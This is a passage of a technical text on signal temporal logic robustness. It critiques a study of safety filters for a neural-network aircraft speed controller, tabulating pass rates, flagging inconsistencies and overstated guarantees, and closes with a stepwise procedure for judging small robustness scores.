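This applies the idea of the error bound before each action, since the prediction has to pass with room for its own error. Beirami and Islam compared the filter with the network alone and with a simpler filter that only limits how fast the throttle can change. They call the simpler one a rule-based STL shield, although as they describe it, it does not evaluate the formula. They tested each version in 20 runs per scenario, with growing disturbances and tighter requirements. The strongest scenario combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle limit, sensor noise, delays and a sudden change of the commanded speed. The table gives the share of passing runs and the mean score:

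| Scenario and requirement | Highest possible score | Network alone | Rate limiter | Prediction filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: within 5% for 10 s | 0.05 | 100%, 0.044 | 100%, 0.044 | 100%, 0.044 |
| Mild: within 4% for 8 s | 0.04 | 100%, 0.030 | 100%, 0.032 | 100%, 0.032 |
| Moderate: within 3% for 6 s | 0.03 | 90%, 0.016 | 95%, 0.021 | 100%, 0.020 |
| Strong: within 2% for 5 s | 0.02 | 60%, 0.006 | 75%, 0.017 | 95%, 0.017 |

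The second column follows from the formula but is not in the paper. With the prediction filter, the mean falls only from 88% to 85% of the ceiling, although the drop from 0.044 to 0.017 seems like a large loss of margin.

The ceiling of 0.02 also reveals an inconsistency in the paper's results for the strong scenario. With the rate limiter, 5 of the 20 runs failed, which means they scored below zero. Even if the other 15 had all scored 0.02, the mean would be below 0.015. The paper reports 0.017, so either the mean or the pass rate must be wrong, or the researchers calculated them in different ways.

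The prediction filter passed 19 of 20 runs in the strong scenario, compared with 12 for the network alone. A gap this large would be unusual if the filter had no effect. Its lead over the rate limiter, which passed 15, is much less certain, since two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. With one failure in 20 runs, the filter's failure probability could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

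The design does not support Beirami and Islam's claim that the results show a "strong probabilistic safety guarantee". The interval misses up to 30% of predictions in normal conditions. Over six steps, the probabilities of a miss can add up to more than 100%, so the calibration guarantees nothing about the whole 0.6 seconds. The strong scenario also differs from the calibration flights in several ways. The method can widen the interval for changed conditions, but the paper gives no figure for how different the conditions were. The simulation tracks only the airspeed and the engine's response, and fixes all other variables at their values for straight and level flight.

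The prediction filter also slows the aircraft's response. When the commanded speed changed from 500 to 450 feet per second, the aircraft settled after about 2.3 seconds with the network alone, 4.7 seconds with the rate limiter, and 6.3 seconds with the prediction filter. All three versions ended up equally close to the new speed. If a second requirement had set a 5-second limit on settling, only the prediction filter, the most cautious version, would have failed it.

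### A procedure for small scores

A tester can judge a small positive score by following the steps below in order. The early steps need only the formula and the recording, and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Compute the exact score, without smoothing or averaging, and note its unit. If it is positive, the recorded trace passed.
2. Find the predicate and the moment that set the score. If the predicate is a trigger, count how often it was true. If it never was, design a test that triggers it before drawing any conclusion about the response.
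3. Work out the highest possible score for this formula and starting state. If the run came close to it, the small number is no sign of poor control.
4. Merge any overlapping or touching ranges in the formula, score the trace again and keep the highest score.
5. Add up the errors from sampling, sensors and the simulator, in the same unit as the score. Write down where each number comes from and whether it is a proven limit, an estimate or a guess.
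6. Compare the score with the total. If the score is higher, the real system passed in this run, subject to the assumptions in step 5. If it is not, the verdict is open.
7. If the verdict is open, reduce the errors before changing the controller. For the cruise controller, samples every 0.01 seconds would cut the sampling error to 0.05 metres. With a sensor error of 0.1 metres, the simulator mismatch would then have to be below 0.25 metres for a score of 0.4 to be enough.
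8. Repeat the run under the same conditions and under slightly harder ones, and use the pass rate and its confidence bound for any claim about similar runs.
9. If the score is still too low, change the controller, and check that the larger margin does not break another requirement.
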